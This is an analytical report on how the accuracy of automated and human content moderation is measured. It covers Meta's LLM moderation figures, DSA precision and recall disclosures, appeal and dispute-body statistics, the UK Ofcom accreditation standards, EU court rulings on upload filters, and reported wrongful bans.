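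It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A result for one model would not show that the other meets Meta's rule. Meta could settle most of these questions by publishing a table of wrongful removals and misses for the reviewers and the AI, divided by language and type of violation, along with the sample size and the model's name.

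### What Meta's employees describe

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who gave a much less favourable account. According to Infobae, they said the automated systems misread context, especially in languages other than English, and often delete content that should stay up. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* reports that some moderation teams had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff. One employee tried to raise problems with particular teams and found that those teams no longer existed. Users also found it harder to reach a person who could reverse a mistake, even if they knew someone at the company.

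Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that Meta's moderation systems combine LLMs with older filtering and classification algorithms, and that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how they rank and classify posts. An employee said this makes it extremely difficult to find the reason for some decisions. Testing an LLM alone could therefore miss errors that arise when it works with the older algorithms.

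The employees spoke anonymously and gave no error rates. People who deal with complaints see many failures and few of the correct decisions, and those whose colleagues have been laid off may be biased against the replacement. Meta also has a financial interest in the switch, which the Financial Times reported should save it billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and denies that it enforces its rules according to users' political views.

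Both accounts could be accurate. An AI could make 13% fewer errors on average and still be less accurate in languages other than English, as in the example above. It could also make more errors in total. If it made 13% fewer errors per decision but twice as many decisions, total errors would rise by 74%. Staff would then see more mistakes and have fewer colleagues to correct them. Their account is a good reason to ask Meta for results by language and for the total number of wrongful removals, but it can't show that the AI is less accurate than the people it replaced.

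### One removal in ten

Meta also publishes an estimate of precision that doesn't depend on a comparison with reviewers. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples content it has acted against, and people label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie. The measure covers most enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram, and the samples include several languages.

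For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that its precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so up to roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. The same report said that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This error rate is much lower because it is a share of all content, including what Meta left up, rather than a share of removals.

Suppose people post 200 billion items in a quarter (Meta says "hundreds of billions") and Meta removes 0.9% of them, or 1.8 billion. If a tenth of those removals are wrong, Meta has wrongly removed 180 million items, or about two million a day. Those mistakes make up 10% of removals and 0.09% of everything posted. The 0.09% figure is the better guide to how likely someone's next post is to be removed by mistake, but someone who has just lost a post should care more about the 10%, which is the chance that an average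 removal was wrong.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Instagram's improvement looks substantial, since the share of wrong removals may have fallen from almost 13% to about 8%. Facebook may not have improved at all, because its rounded figures of "more than 90%" and "around 91%" are consistent with a precision of 90.8% in both periods. They are also consistent with a rise to 91.3%, which would have happened if 10% of removals had been wrong and LLMs had cut that share by 13%.

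Even a clear rise in precision would not show that AI had caused it. The measure combines decisions by software with decisions by reviewers, so it can't show which is more accurate. A platform can also raise precision by removing only the most obvious violations, and Meta says it reduced mistakes in 2025 partly by using automated systems in a more targeted way. Precision doesn't measure how many violations a platform misses.

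The average could also hide large differences between topics. If 90% of removals were for spam, with a precision of 95%, and 10% were of political posts, with a precision of 55%, overall precision would be 91% even though nearly half of the political removals were wrong.

The human labellers also make some errors. Suppose true precision is 95% and labellers get 5% of violating items and 5% of non-violating items wrong. Measured precision would be 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so the platform would look less accurate than it is. Labellers could also err in Meta's favour. Meta acted against every item in the sample, and a labeller who knows this may be reluctant to contradict the original decision. Mixing in posts that Meta left up would prevent labellers from guessing that decision.

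To measure misses, Meta reports prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks a rule. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop Meta attributes to LLMs. This is some evidence that the models catch violations that older systems missed. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next reports onward, so the method may have changed between the two measurements. If similar models both remove nudity and look for what remains, an image that one misses the other may also miss, and prevalence will look lower than it is. Changes in human labelling can also change measured prevalence. Meta attributed earlier increases largely to better training for reviewers.

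That report also mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. Such failures barely show up in quarterly averages. If the number had doubled for three days, the quarter's total would have risen by about 3%. Those three days could still have been much worse for the affected users than any ordinary week, so a platform should publish figures for its worst days as well as its averages.

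### Accuracy figures under EU law

The DSA requires platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation, and since the second half of 2025 the largest platforms have had to use a common template. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures. The last column below is calculated from the other three and estimates what share of the material used to measure accuracy broke a rule.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
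|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
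| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

YouTube's figures for user content could all be correct, even though they seem contradictory. If about 10,800 of a million items break a rule, a recall of 0.0015 means the system catches about 16 of them. With a precision of 0.864, it also removes about three items that break no rule. It misses nearly 10,800 violations, but these are only 1.08% of all the items, so its accuracy is 98.9%. A system that removed nothing would have almost exactly the same accuracy. If 5,000 posts in a million broke a rule, Facebook could miss nearly half of them and still have an accuracy of 99.75%, which rounds to 1.00.

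YouTube's recall figure can't plausibly cover all its moderation of videos and comments in the EU. YouTube reported that it took about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service in those six months. If 86% of them were correct and represented only 0.15% of all violations, users would have posted about 17 billion violations, or 36 for every monthly user in the EU. The figure may be so low because YouTube counts a violation as caught only if software made the decision alone, and sends most of what it detects to reviewers. Its recall for ads is 0.9996, so it may measure recall differently for ads than for videos and comments.

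The implied shares in the table suggest that the platforms did not measure the same thing. Let V be the share of violations in the material, A the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall. The share of decisions that are wrong, 1 − A, consists of misses, V(1 − R), and wrongful removals, VR(1 − P)/P. Therefore

V = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

For TikTok, this gives 0.082/0.085, or about 96%. That is far too high for TikTok videos as a whole, so TikTok probably tested its system on material that it had already flagged or removed. If so, its recall figure leaves out most of the violations that nobody noticed. On such material, a system that removed everything would have 96% precision and perfect recall. For Facebook and Instagram, V is low enough to be consistent with an ordinary feed. Facebook ranks near the bottom on recall, but its test may have been harder and more useful.

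Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84. Under the usual definitions, these can't all come from one set of decisions, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least about 0.90. Snapchat may have averaged figures for different countries or calculated each measure from different data. The calculation for the other platforms assumes that each platform's figures do come from one set of decisions and follow the usual definitions. Rounding also makes some of the shares rough, especially Pinterest's.

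The language figures are also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, X covered seven, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which is a poor substitute where people post in several languages. Meta's figures could help check its employees' complaint about languages other than English, but only for official EU languages, which do not include Arabic or Turkish, for example.

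Facebook's reported precision of 0.96 for automated moderation in the EU is also higher than the "more than 90%" Meta gave for roughly the same period, a global figure that includes decisions by reviewers. The difference doesn't show that reviewers are less accurate than the software, because reviewers may handle harder posts and the two figures may be based on different definitions.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that the common format makes it easy to compare the volume of decisions across platforms. The quality of those decisions is harder to compare. The largest platforms must report twice a year. The first deadline was in late February 2026, so on the same schedule, reports for the first half of 2026 would have been due in late August. If YouTube's recall rises from 0.15% to 90% in a later report, a change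 in how recall is defined will be a more likely cause than a better system.

### Davy's case for precision and recall

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, who previously worked as a data scientist on user safety at the design company Canva, argues that the law asks for the wrong figures. He distinguishes operational metrics, such as the number of removals and appeals, from evaluation metrics, which also require people to judge whether the decisions were right. The first kind can't reveal the second, much as crime statistics leave out unreported crimes.

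He gives the example of Meta's rules on adult nudity and sexual activity. In late 2024, Meta's actions under these rules roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more violations, Meta might have become better at finding them, or it might have removed more posts that broke no rules. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals increased. Nobody can calculate by how much, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal.

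Davy connects each measure to a right that the DSA is meant to protect. Precision reflects how far a platform restricts legitimate expression, while recall reflects how well it protects users from harmful content. A platform that had to publish both could not use a rise in one to hide a fall in the other.

He also points out that companies already calculate such measures for internal use. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision, recall and similar measures for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate the figures. This is a real difficulty, but a platform could separately report the posts on which its labellers disagree. Davy's statement that Meta has not released precision estimates has been out of date since December 2025. His complaint still applies to recall, for which prevalence is an incomplete substitute,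 and to human decisions, which Meta doesn't report separately.

According to Davy, the EU largely adopted measures that platforms were already publishing voluntarily. The only exception is the requirement for "indicators of accuracy", which he considers essentially meaningless in practice. The requirement also applies only to automated systems. Even perfectly completed templates would therefore lack human moderators' precision and recall, so nobody could use them to compare an AI with human moderators.

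The law itself lists what platforms must report, so changing the list would be slow. Davy therefore suggests that regulators ask the largest platforms for evaluation metrics in their yearly assessments of risks to society, and that researchers use their right under the DSA to request internal data.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 supports Davy's claim that current disclosures are inadequate, but it also shows that requiring companies to report precision and recall isn't enough. Regulators would also have to specify the material on which these are measured, ideally a random sample of everything users post. Independent labellers should check at least part of the sample, since otherwise the company is still assessing its own accuracy.

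### What appeals can show

TikTok reinstated about 9 million of the 204.5 million videos it removed in the third quarter of 2025, or 4.4%. Skai's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* reports that EU users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since the DSA took effect, and that platforms have reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30%. Neither percentage is an error rate, and the first is lower mainly because it is a share of all removals, not just contested decisions.

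If none of the reinstated videos broke the rules, at least 4.4% of TikTok's removals were mistakes. The true share is probably higher, because some people never appeal and others lose appeals they should have won. Even 4.4% is more than the 2.4% implied by TikTok's reported precision of 0.976. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the precision covers automated decisions in the EU, while the reinstatements cover more. Still, TikTok's precision would be a poor estimate of how often its removals are wrong in general.

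To get from a reversal rate to an error rate, we would need to know who appeals. Let k be the number of times likelier a wrongly treated user is to appeal than a rightly treated one. If reviewers always decide appeals correctly,

odds that a decision was wrong = odds that an appeal succeeds / k.

A reversal rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. If k is 10, the odds that an average decision was wrong are 3 to 70, a probability of about 4%. The table gives the results for other values of k and for a reversal rate of 74%.

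| How much likelier wrongly treated users are to appeal | Share of decisions that are wrong if 30% of appeals succeed | If 74% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 30% | 74% |
| 10 times | 4% | 22% |
| 100 times | 0.4% | 3% |

Nobody outside the platforms knows k, and it could be below 1. If spammers automatically contested every removal while ordinary users gave up, the error rate would be higher than the reversal rate. The value of k may also differ between groups. If speakers of one language don't understand the appeal form, only the most determined of them will use it, and their reversal rate can't be fairly compared with that of other users.

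Platforms can influence these numbers without changing the accuracy of their decisions. If it becomes harder to appeal, as Meta's employees say it has, fewer people will try and the number of reinstatements will fall, which would look like an improvement. A platform that advertises its appeals process and gives reviewers enough time may look worse because more of its mistakes are appealed and reversed.

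Appeals are more useful for detecting a change within one platform, provided the appeals process stays the same. A sudden rise in successful appeals under one rule is a good reason to investigate, as in Davy's example. A single appeal can also uncover a mistake that the model has repeated in thousands of cases. To measure how common such mistakes are, the platform would have to send a random sample of uncontested decisions to the people who decide appeals.

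### Appeals Centre Europe

People in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but its rulings don't bind the platforms. It began with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision was consistent with the platform's policies, with reference to human rights. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour.

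Default decisions make it easy to misread the Centre's results. RTÉ reported that users won more than three-quarters of the decisions in the Centre's first report, which ended in August 2025, but about two-thirds of those wins were defaults. In the latest report, the Centre disagreed with the platforms at a similar rate, 74%, but according to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*, this figure covers only the nearly 5,000 decisions between October 2025 and September 2026 in which the Centre could review the content.

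The Centre issued more than 16,800 decisions in that period. In about 10,000 it received no content and found for the user by default, and in another 1,950 it found for the platform because the case fell outside the law's scope. Users won about 80% of all decisions, but the Centre reviewed the content and found the platform wrong in only about 22%. A default shows only that the platform did not provide what the Centre needed to decide, not whether the platform was right about the post.

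In 2025, YouTube explained this by saying the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to Black Belt News Network (2025). The Centre reports that some platforms say they can't locate the content, or send only the text of a user's profile. The gap between disputes received and disputes reviewed is greatest for suspended accounts. By March 2026, the Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but had been able to review fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of those. The overturn rate for all suspensions would be higher if platforms sent only the cases they expected to win, and might be lower if they could find only unusual ones.

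Selection also affects the disputes that the Centre does review. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 59% of the decisions for which it had the content. The rate was 52% for removed posts and 63% for posts that platforms had left up after a report. Almost half of the reviewed cases (1,433 of 2,907) involved posts reported as hate speech that platforms had left up. The Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 70% of these cases and 48% of the others.

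Civil society organisations had brought the cases behind more than 1,000 of the hate-speech decisions, according to *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, a German news report. Such groups probably choose posts that they think clearly break the rules. Their success is good evidence that platforms leave up many clear violations even after someone reports them. But it is very little evidence of how often platforms are right about reported posts in general, let alone about posts that nobody reports.

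The rise from 59% to 74% also does not prove that moderation became worse, because the two periods share six months and the mix of cases changed. The later period included 1,000 cases in which platforms had left up possible fraud, and the Centre found violations in 86% of them. Without those cases, the rate would still have been about 71%, so they explain only about three of the fifteen points. An increase in cases from YouTube, where the Centre overturned 93% of the decisions it reviewed, may explain some of the rest. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026) reports that another dispute body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings in 2025, but User Rights may receive different kinds of disputes and apply different standards.

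The Centre's breakdowns by platform, policy and type of dispute don't separate automated decisions from human ones. Either an AI or a human moderator may have removed the artistic photograph that Facebook restored after a ruling in the photographer's favour. If platforms told the Centre how they had made each decision, it could compare the reversal rates for automated and human decisions. But the comparison would be fair only if both kinds of decision involved equally difficult disputes and users were equally likely to challenge them.

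## Regulators' and courts' tests for automated detection

Platforms mostly choose their own measures of moderation accuracy, which makes their figures hard to compare. A regulator can set the test instead, as the United Kingdom has done for software that detects terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The scoring rules described below come from the May draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote the draft as advice to the Secretary of State, who could change it before approving the final standards.

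### What the UK standards decide

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice, which orders a platform or search engine to use a particular detection tool. The order can cover terrorism content only if it is shared publicly, but it can cover child sexual exploitation and abuse content in private messages too. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, must first have accredited the tool as meeting the minimum standards.

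Accreditation has no other purpose. It doesn't mean Ofcom endorses a tool or will order anyone to use it. Developers apply voluntarily, and platforms can install unaccredited tools. Meta, for example, does not need accreditation to replace its reviewers with LLMs.

Before ordering a platform to use a tool, Ofcom must obtain an expert's report, warn the platform and give it a chance to respond. Ofcom must also be satisfied that the order is necessary and proportionate. It must consider how common and harmful the content is, what the platform already does about it, the likely effects on free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether a less intrusive measure would work. An order can last up to three years and can require the platform to run a complaints procedure for users whose content it takes down.

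The draft sets the same pass marks for tools that act alone and tools that only alert a moderator. Ofcom asks in its sample application form whether people would review all, some or none of what the tool detects, but the answer doesn't change the scores a developer needs. Ofcom could make up for this later by requiring human moderation in the order. If it doesn't, a tool that deletes files by itself will have needed no better evidence than one whose mistakes a moderator can catch.

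### How the draft scoring works

The draft lists 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness (which includes resistance to people who try to fool the tool) and maintainability. Developers answer questions about each objective. Graders give an answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or appears misleading. The score for an objective is

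points earned / (5 × number of questions) × 100.

A tool needs to score at least 80 out of 100 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on each of the other 15 objectives, 60 on each principle and 60 overall. A limited answer earns 1 mark out of 5, so a tool can't reach 80 on an objective unless at least three-quarters of its answers get full marks. If there were four questions about performance metrics, grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would add up to 16 out of 20, or 80, and the tool would pass that objective. Grades of 5, 5, 1 and 1 would add up to 12 out of 20, or 60, and it would fail.

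The overall score is a weighted average of the scores for technical performance (T), fairness (F), robustness (R) and maintainability (M):

0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M.

This last requirement is redundant, because a tool that scores at least 60 on every principle must also average at least 60, whatever the weights. The weights therefore never affect whether a tool passes, and maintainability matters as much as each of the other three principles despite its 10% weight.

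Five of Ofcom's published sample questions concern performance metrics: overall test results, difficult cases, performance over time, the effect of different kinds of input, and confidence scores. To get full marks on overall results, a developer needs independently verified results from large, representative tests, broken down by language and type of content where relevant. A developer that reports its own results from limited data gets 1 point. If it gets full marks on the other four questions, it scores 21 out of 25, or 84%. A tool could therefore pass this objective without an independent check of its overall false positive rate.

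Even with a zero on overall results, the developer would score 20 out of 25, which is exactly the 80% pass mark. Ofcom describes the false positive rate as a mandatory metric, so graders would probably reject an application without one, even though it could still reach the pass mark. Ofcom may use different questions once the scheme is running.

### No limit on the false positive rate

The draft requires developers to measure the false positive rate but sets no limit on it. Suppose two tools scan the same billion images, of which 10,000 show child abuse.

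| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Abuse images found | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Innocent images flagged | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 90% |

If both developers tested their tools equally well, both could get full marks for evidence. The results must also show that the tool can detect the content, and the developer must have used them to decide that the tool is suitable. A grader could refuse Tool A on that ground, but the draft doesn't set an error rate above which a tool is unsuitable.

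The harm from such mistakes can be severe. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, told Ofcom that the standards should protect people from being wrongly associated with terrorist or child abuse material. Ofcom responded to concerns about users' rights partly by setting the higher pass mark of 80 for performance metrics and making every objective compulsory.

Ofcom leaves the acceptable error rate open because it wants principles that suit many kinds of tool and doesn't know at the accreditation stage which service would use each one. It expects to consider the false positive rate when it decides whether to issue an order. Ofcom's reasons count against a single limit, since the right balance between wrongful removals and misses depends on what a platform does with flagged files. But the application form already includes a question about this, so Ofcom could have proposed one limit for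 tools that alert a moderator and a stricter one for tools that delete content by themselves.

The draft also lets developers leave out some evidence. Some developers have built their tools without access to the training data or to the material the tool processes, which is a particular problem with child abuse images. If Ofcom accepts such a developer's explanation, graders can exclude up to three objectives from the calculation, which concern comparison with expert human judgement, bias, and data processing. Without the last two, the fairness score would depend only on whether Ofcom and potential users could understand how the tool makes decisions. A tool could then score 100 for fairness without any evidence about whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others.

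### Why Ofcom chose an audit without compulsory tests

In December 2024, Ofcom consulted on whether to assess detection tools only by auditing each developer's evidence or also by independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or another assessor would run all tools of the same kind on the same data. In May 2026, it recommended the audit alone. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) attributes the decision to legal, technical and cost concerns and notes that Ofcom rejected compulsory testing only "for now".

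Ofcom expected independent tests to be expensive for itself and for developers, who might then choose not to apply because the scheme is voluntary. The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime, asked who would legally supply and store the real abuse images that such tests might need. If no developer gets a tool accredited, Ofcom cannot order any platform to use one, so it tried to set standards no higher than necessary.

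That last reason is weak, because the standards are meant to stop Ofcom from requiring tools that aren't accurate enough. Ofcom itself says that if no tool met the standards, probably none was accurate enough, and that being unable to require one would be in line with the Act.

Ofcom also declined to make developers test their tools on a prescribed data set, because it could not easily check whether they had run the tests honestly. But developers can just as easily manipulate tests they design themselves, and the audit relies heavily on those. Independent testing would address this problem, and limiting it to tools that Ofcom is about to order a platform to use would make it cheaper. Ofcom says it will consider "independent compatibility testing" at that stage, but has not promised to do it in every case.

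Respondents to the consultation raised other objections, most of which Ofcom plans to deal with later.

| Objection | Ofcom's reply |
|---|---|
| Terrorism content depends more on context than abuse images do, so it needs separate standards | Broad principles can apply to both |
| Databases of known illegal files contain mistakes | Ofcom would consider this before issuing an order |
| Scanning private messages undermines end-to-end encryption | The Act rules out no type of technology, and Ofcom would weigh users' rights before issuing an order |
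| Accreditation should include a human rights assessment | Such an assessment works better once Ofcom knows which service is involved |
| Tools need continuous evaluation on the platform that will use them | Ofcom doesn't yet know which platform that is, and may test compatibility later |
| Developers need to know which updates would end a tool's accreditation | Ofcom will decide this when it sets up the scheme |

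The reply about updates matters most for LLMs, because a new prompt or model version can change their error rates. Developers could replace the model Ofcom assessed with an unassessed one if accreditation survived every update, but they might put off fixing mistakes if every update ended it. Ofcom could require a short new test on a fixed sample whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes, and a full assessment only if the results differ by more than a stated amount.

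### Ofcom's criteria for proactive technology

Ofcom also recommends safety measures in codes of practice, which platforms can follow to meet their duties under the Act. In June 2025, it proposed that some platforms should use "proactive technology", software that looks for harmful content before anyone reports it. Under the draft measures, each platform would itself assess whether a suitable tool was available and whether it was accurate, effective and free from bias. By contrast, Ofcom or its appointee decides whether to accredit a tool for use in a Technology Notice.

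The draft guidance acknowledges that platforms must balance wrongful removals against missed detections for the technology to work proportionately. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* objects that another legal test comes before proportionality. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction on free expression must be "prescribed by law", which means that people must be able to work out with reasonable certainty what the rule requires. This applies even when the restriction has a worthy aim, such as protecting children.

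Suppose two similar platforms use the same classifier to detect posts that encourage suicide. One sets a threshold at which 95% of removals are correct, while the other catches more violations but half of its removals are mistakes. If both can say they have struck an appropriate balance, a user who writes about her own depression cannot predict from the guidance whether her post is likely to stay up. The platforms can't be sure how many mistakes Ofcom would tolerate either.

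Ofcom has a good reason not to set one figure for all services, since a forum for people in crisis and a video game chat need different thresholds. The criticism still holds, though, because a flexible rule can also be predictable. Ofcom could, for example, publish worked examples of the error rates it would accept for labels, removals and bans, and require each platform to publish its chosen threshold and the results. Users would then know what to expect from each platform, even if platforms chose differently. The minimum standards for Technology Notices are also vague, but this does less harm because Ofcom must examine each order separately before it affects anyone.

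### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA sets no minimum accuracy for moderation systems, but article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors assess whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including those to publish accuracy figures, explain its decisions and assess risks to society. Their opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative.

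The company chooses its auditor, though the DSA limits conflicts of interest. For example, the auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, so the auditor can check things that outsiders can't, such as whether the company drew its test sample from ordinary posts or only from posts it had already flagged. The European Commission's rules for these audits require a "reasonable level of assurance", which in auditing means high but not absolute confidence, and provide for tests of algorithmic systems.

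An audit checks only whether a platform has met its duties. A platform that truthfully reports that its software catches 0.15% of violations has met its duty to report, however poor the result. Audits should be better at exposing figures that can't be right, such as Snapchat's combination of accuracy, precision and recall. A positive audit opinion would therefore be some evidence that a platform's figures are reliable, but it wouldn't be evidence that its moderation is reliable.

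If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to report how it will make them, or to justify not making them and explain what it will do instead. If the auditor could not examine something or reach a conclusion, the auditor must explain why in the report. The platform can usually keep using the system in the meantime.

### The EU Court of Justice on upload filters

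Courts have considered whether a law may require filtering at all. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (case C-401/19), Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to strike down part of the 2019 copyright directive. Its Article 17 makes content-sharing platforms liable for users' infringing uploads unless, among other things, they have made best efforts to keep out works that copyright holders have identified. Poland argued that this forced platforms to install filters that would block lawful speech.

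In April 2022, the Court agreed that platforms with very large numbers of uploads have to use automated filters to comply, and that this restricts free expression. It still dismissed Poland's case because the directive contains safeguards. Platforms' cooperation with copyright holders must not block lawful uploads, users can complain, and a person has to review those complaints.

The Court also said that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content. It had used the same reasoning in 2012, when it ruled against a court order that would have made the social network Netlog filter everything its users stored. The 2022 judgment did not set a maximum error rate or define "adequately".

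To meet the Court's test, a filter must be able to recognise unlawful uploads, which is harder than recognising copied material. Suppose a filter finds 1,000 videos that contain clips from a film, and every match is correct. If 200 of them are reviews or parodies that may lawfully use the clips, the filter's precision is 100% for finding the film but only 80% for finding infringements. A company that reported only the first figure would not have shown that its filter meets the test.

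The Court held that platforms cannot be required to block an upload if they would have to make an independent legal assessment to know that it was unlawful. Copyright holders first have to supply the relevant and necessary information about their works, and in some cases infringing content will stay online until they send a notice. Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had gone further in his 2021 opinion, arguing that platforms should presume ambiguous uploads to be lawful and should not block them in advance.

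This resembles automating only high-confidence cases, except that doubtful uploads stay online, whereas many platforms send them to a reviewer. Leaving them online suits copyright, since a parody wrongly blocked on election day loses much of its value, while a copyright holder can usually be compensated later for an infringement. This default would be much harder to defend for child abuse images, because each further viewing harms the victim and there are few lawful uses that a filter could confuse with a known image.

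### When the evidence has a gap

Suppose a developer has tested a classifier for terrorist propaganda thoroughly in English but never in Arabic. The classifier might mistake Arabic news reports about an attack for praise of it, and nobody would know how often.

The UK accreditation scheme requires the developer to produce the evidence. If the classifier is meant for Arabic posts, the missing tests would probably reduce its grade for overall results from 5 to 1. With full marks on the other sample questions, it would still score 84 on performance metrics and might be accredited. The burden would then shift to Ofcom, which would have to be satisfied that ordering a platform to use the classifier was necessary and proportionate. Ofcom could not order the use of an unaccredited classifier, even an excellent one.

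Under the draft measures on proactive technology, each platform would decide how much the missing Arabic tests mattered. One platform could reject the classifier as unproven in Arabic, while another could accept it because the English results were good. Unless Ofcom challenged the second platform's decision, Arabic speakers would bear the risk of errors.

A DSA auditor might find no breach in the platform's accuracy report, because the report only has to cover the EU's official languages, which don't include Arabic. The auditor could still raise the problem when examining the platform's assessment of risks to free expression. If the platform had no data on Arabic posts, the auditor could recommend collecting some, but the classifier could keep removing posts in the meantime.

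The Court's reasoning is the least favourable to the classifier. The Court objected to filters that *might* not distinguish adequately, which suggests that a serious unresolved risk could be enough to make compulsory filtering unlawful. If an EU law required platforms to use this classifier on Arabic posts, those defending the law would need either evidence that the classifier could tell reporting from propaganda or safeguards that kept doubtful posts online. The judgment has less bearing on a platform that voluntarily uses the classifier to enforce its own rules. The DSA requires such a platform to enforce those rules diligently and with regard to free expression, but does not explicitly require it to test the classifier in Arabic first.

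## Reported cases of wrongful removals and bans

A deleted joke and a closed email account each count as one mistake in an accuracy figure. Reports from journalists, users and the companies themselves describe how such mistakes affect people, and sometimes show where the process went wrong. In some of the best-documented cases, a person had reviewed the decision or was supposed to review it.

### A father's medical photographs

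In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen penis to keep track of the problem. A nurse then asked the family for pictures for a doctor to look at before a video appointment. The father's phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as child sexual abuse. Unlike PhotoDNA, this classifier looks for abuse images nobody has catalogued. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), which calls the father Mark, reports that a human moderator would have checked the photographs before Google acted.

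Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account. He asked for a review and explained his son's infection, but Google refused to restore the account and gave no further reason. Within a week of the photographs, police had searched his Google data for evidence of child exploitation. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to contact Mark but couldn't, because Google had shut down Mark's phone number and email address. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. He appealed again with the police report, and Google still refused to restore the account.

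The same thing happened to a father in Houston a day after Mark's troubles began. A detective cleared him after reading his messages to the paediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either.

Google stood by both decisions. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs and had later found, in his account, a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't check the video, but thought it was probably a family moment with his wife and son. The reporter, who saw the photographs, found it understandable that Google had flagged them.

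EFF, an American digital rights group, blames both the algorithm and the employees who reviewed what it flagged. More reviewers of the same images might not have helped, since an explicit photograph of a child looks much the same whether or not a nurse asked for it. The Houston detective reached a different conclusion because he had the messages that explained the photographs. Mark had given Google a similar explanation in his first appeal, so Google had a chance to correct the mistake within days.

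Google built the classifier to find abused children whom nobody had yet identified. The American centre that receives such reports said it alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. According to the New York Times, that total included the two boys.

### Meta's account bans

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook or Instagram, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Many said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta acknowledged it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

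One of them, a former teacher in London, lost his Instagram account in May over an alleged breach of those rules. He spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and agreed with the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Instagram banned him again, and Facebook banned him for the first time. Facebook restored his account two days later, but Instagram did not.

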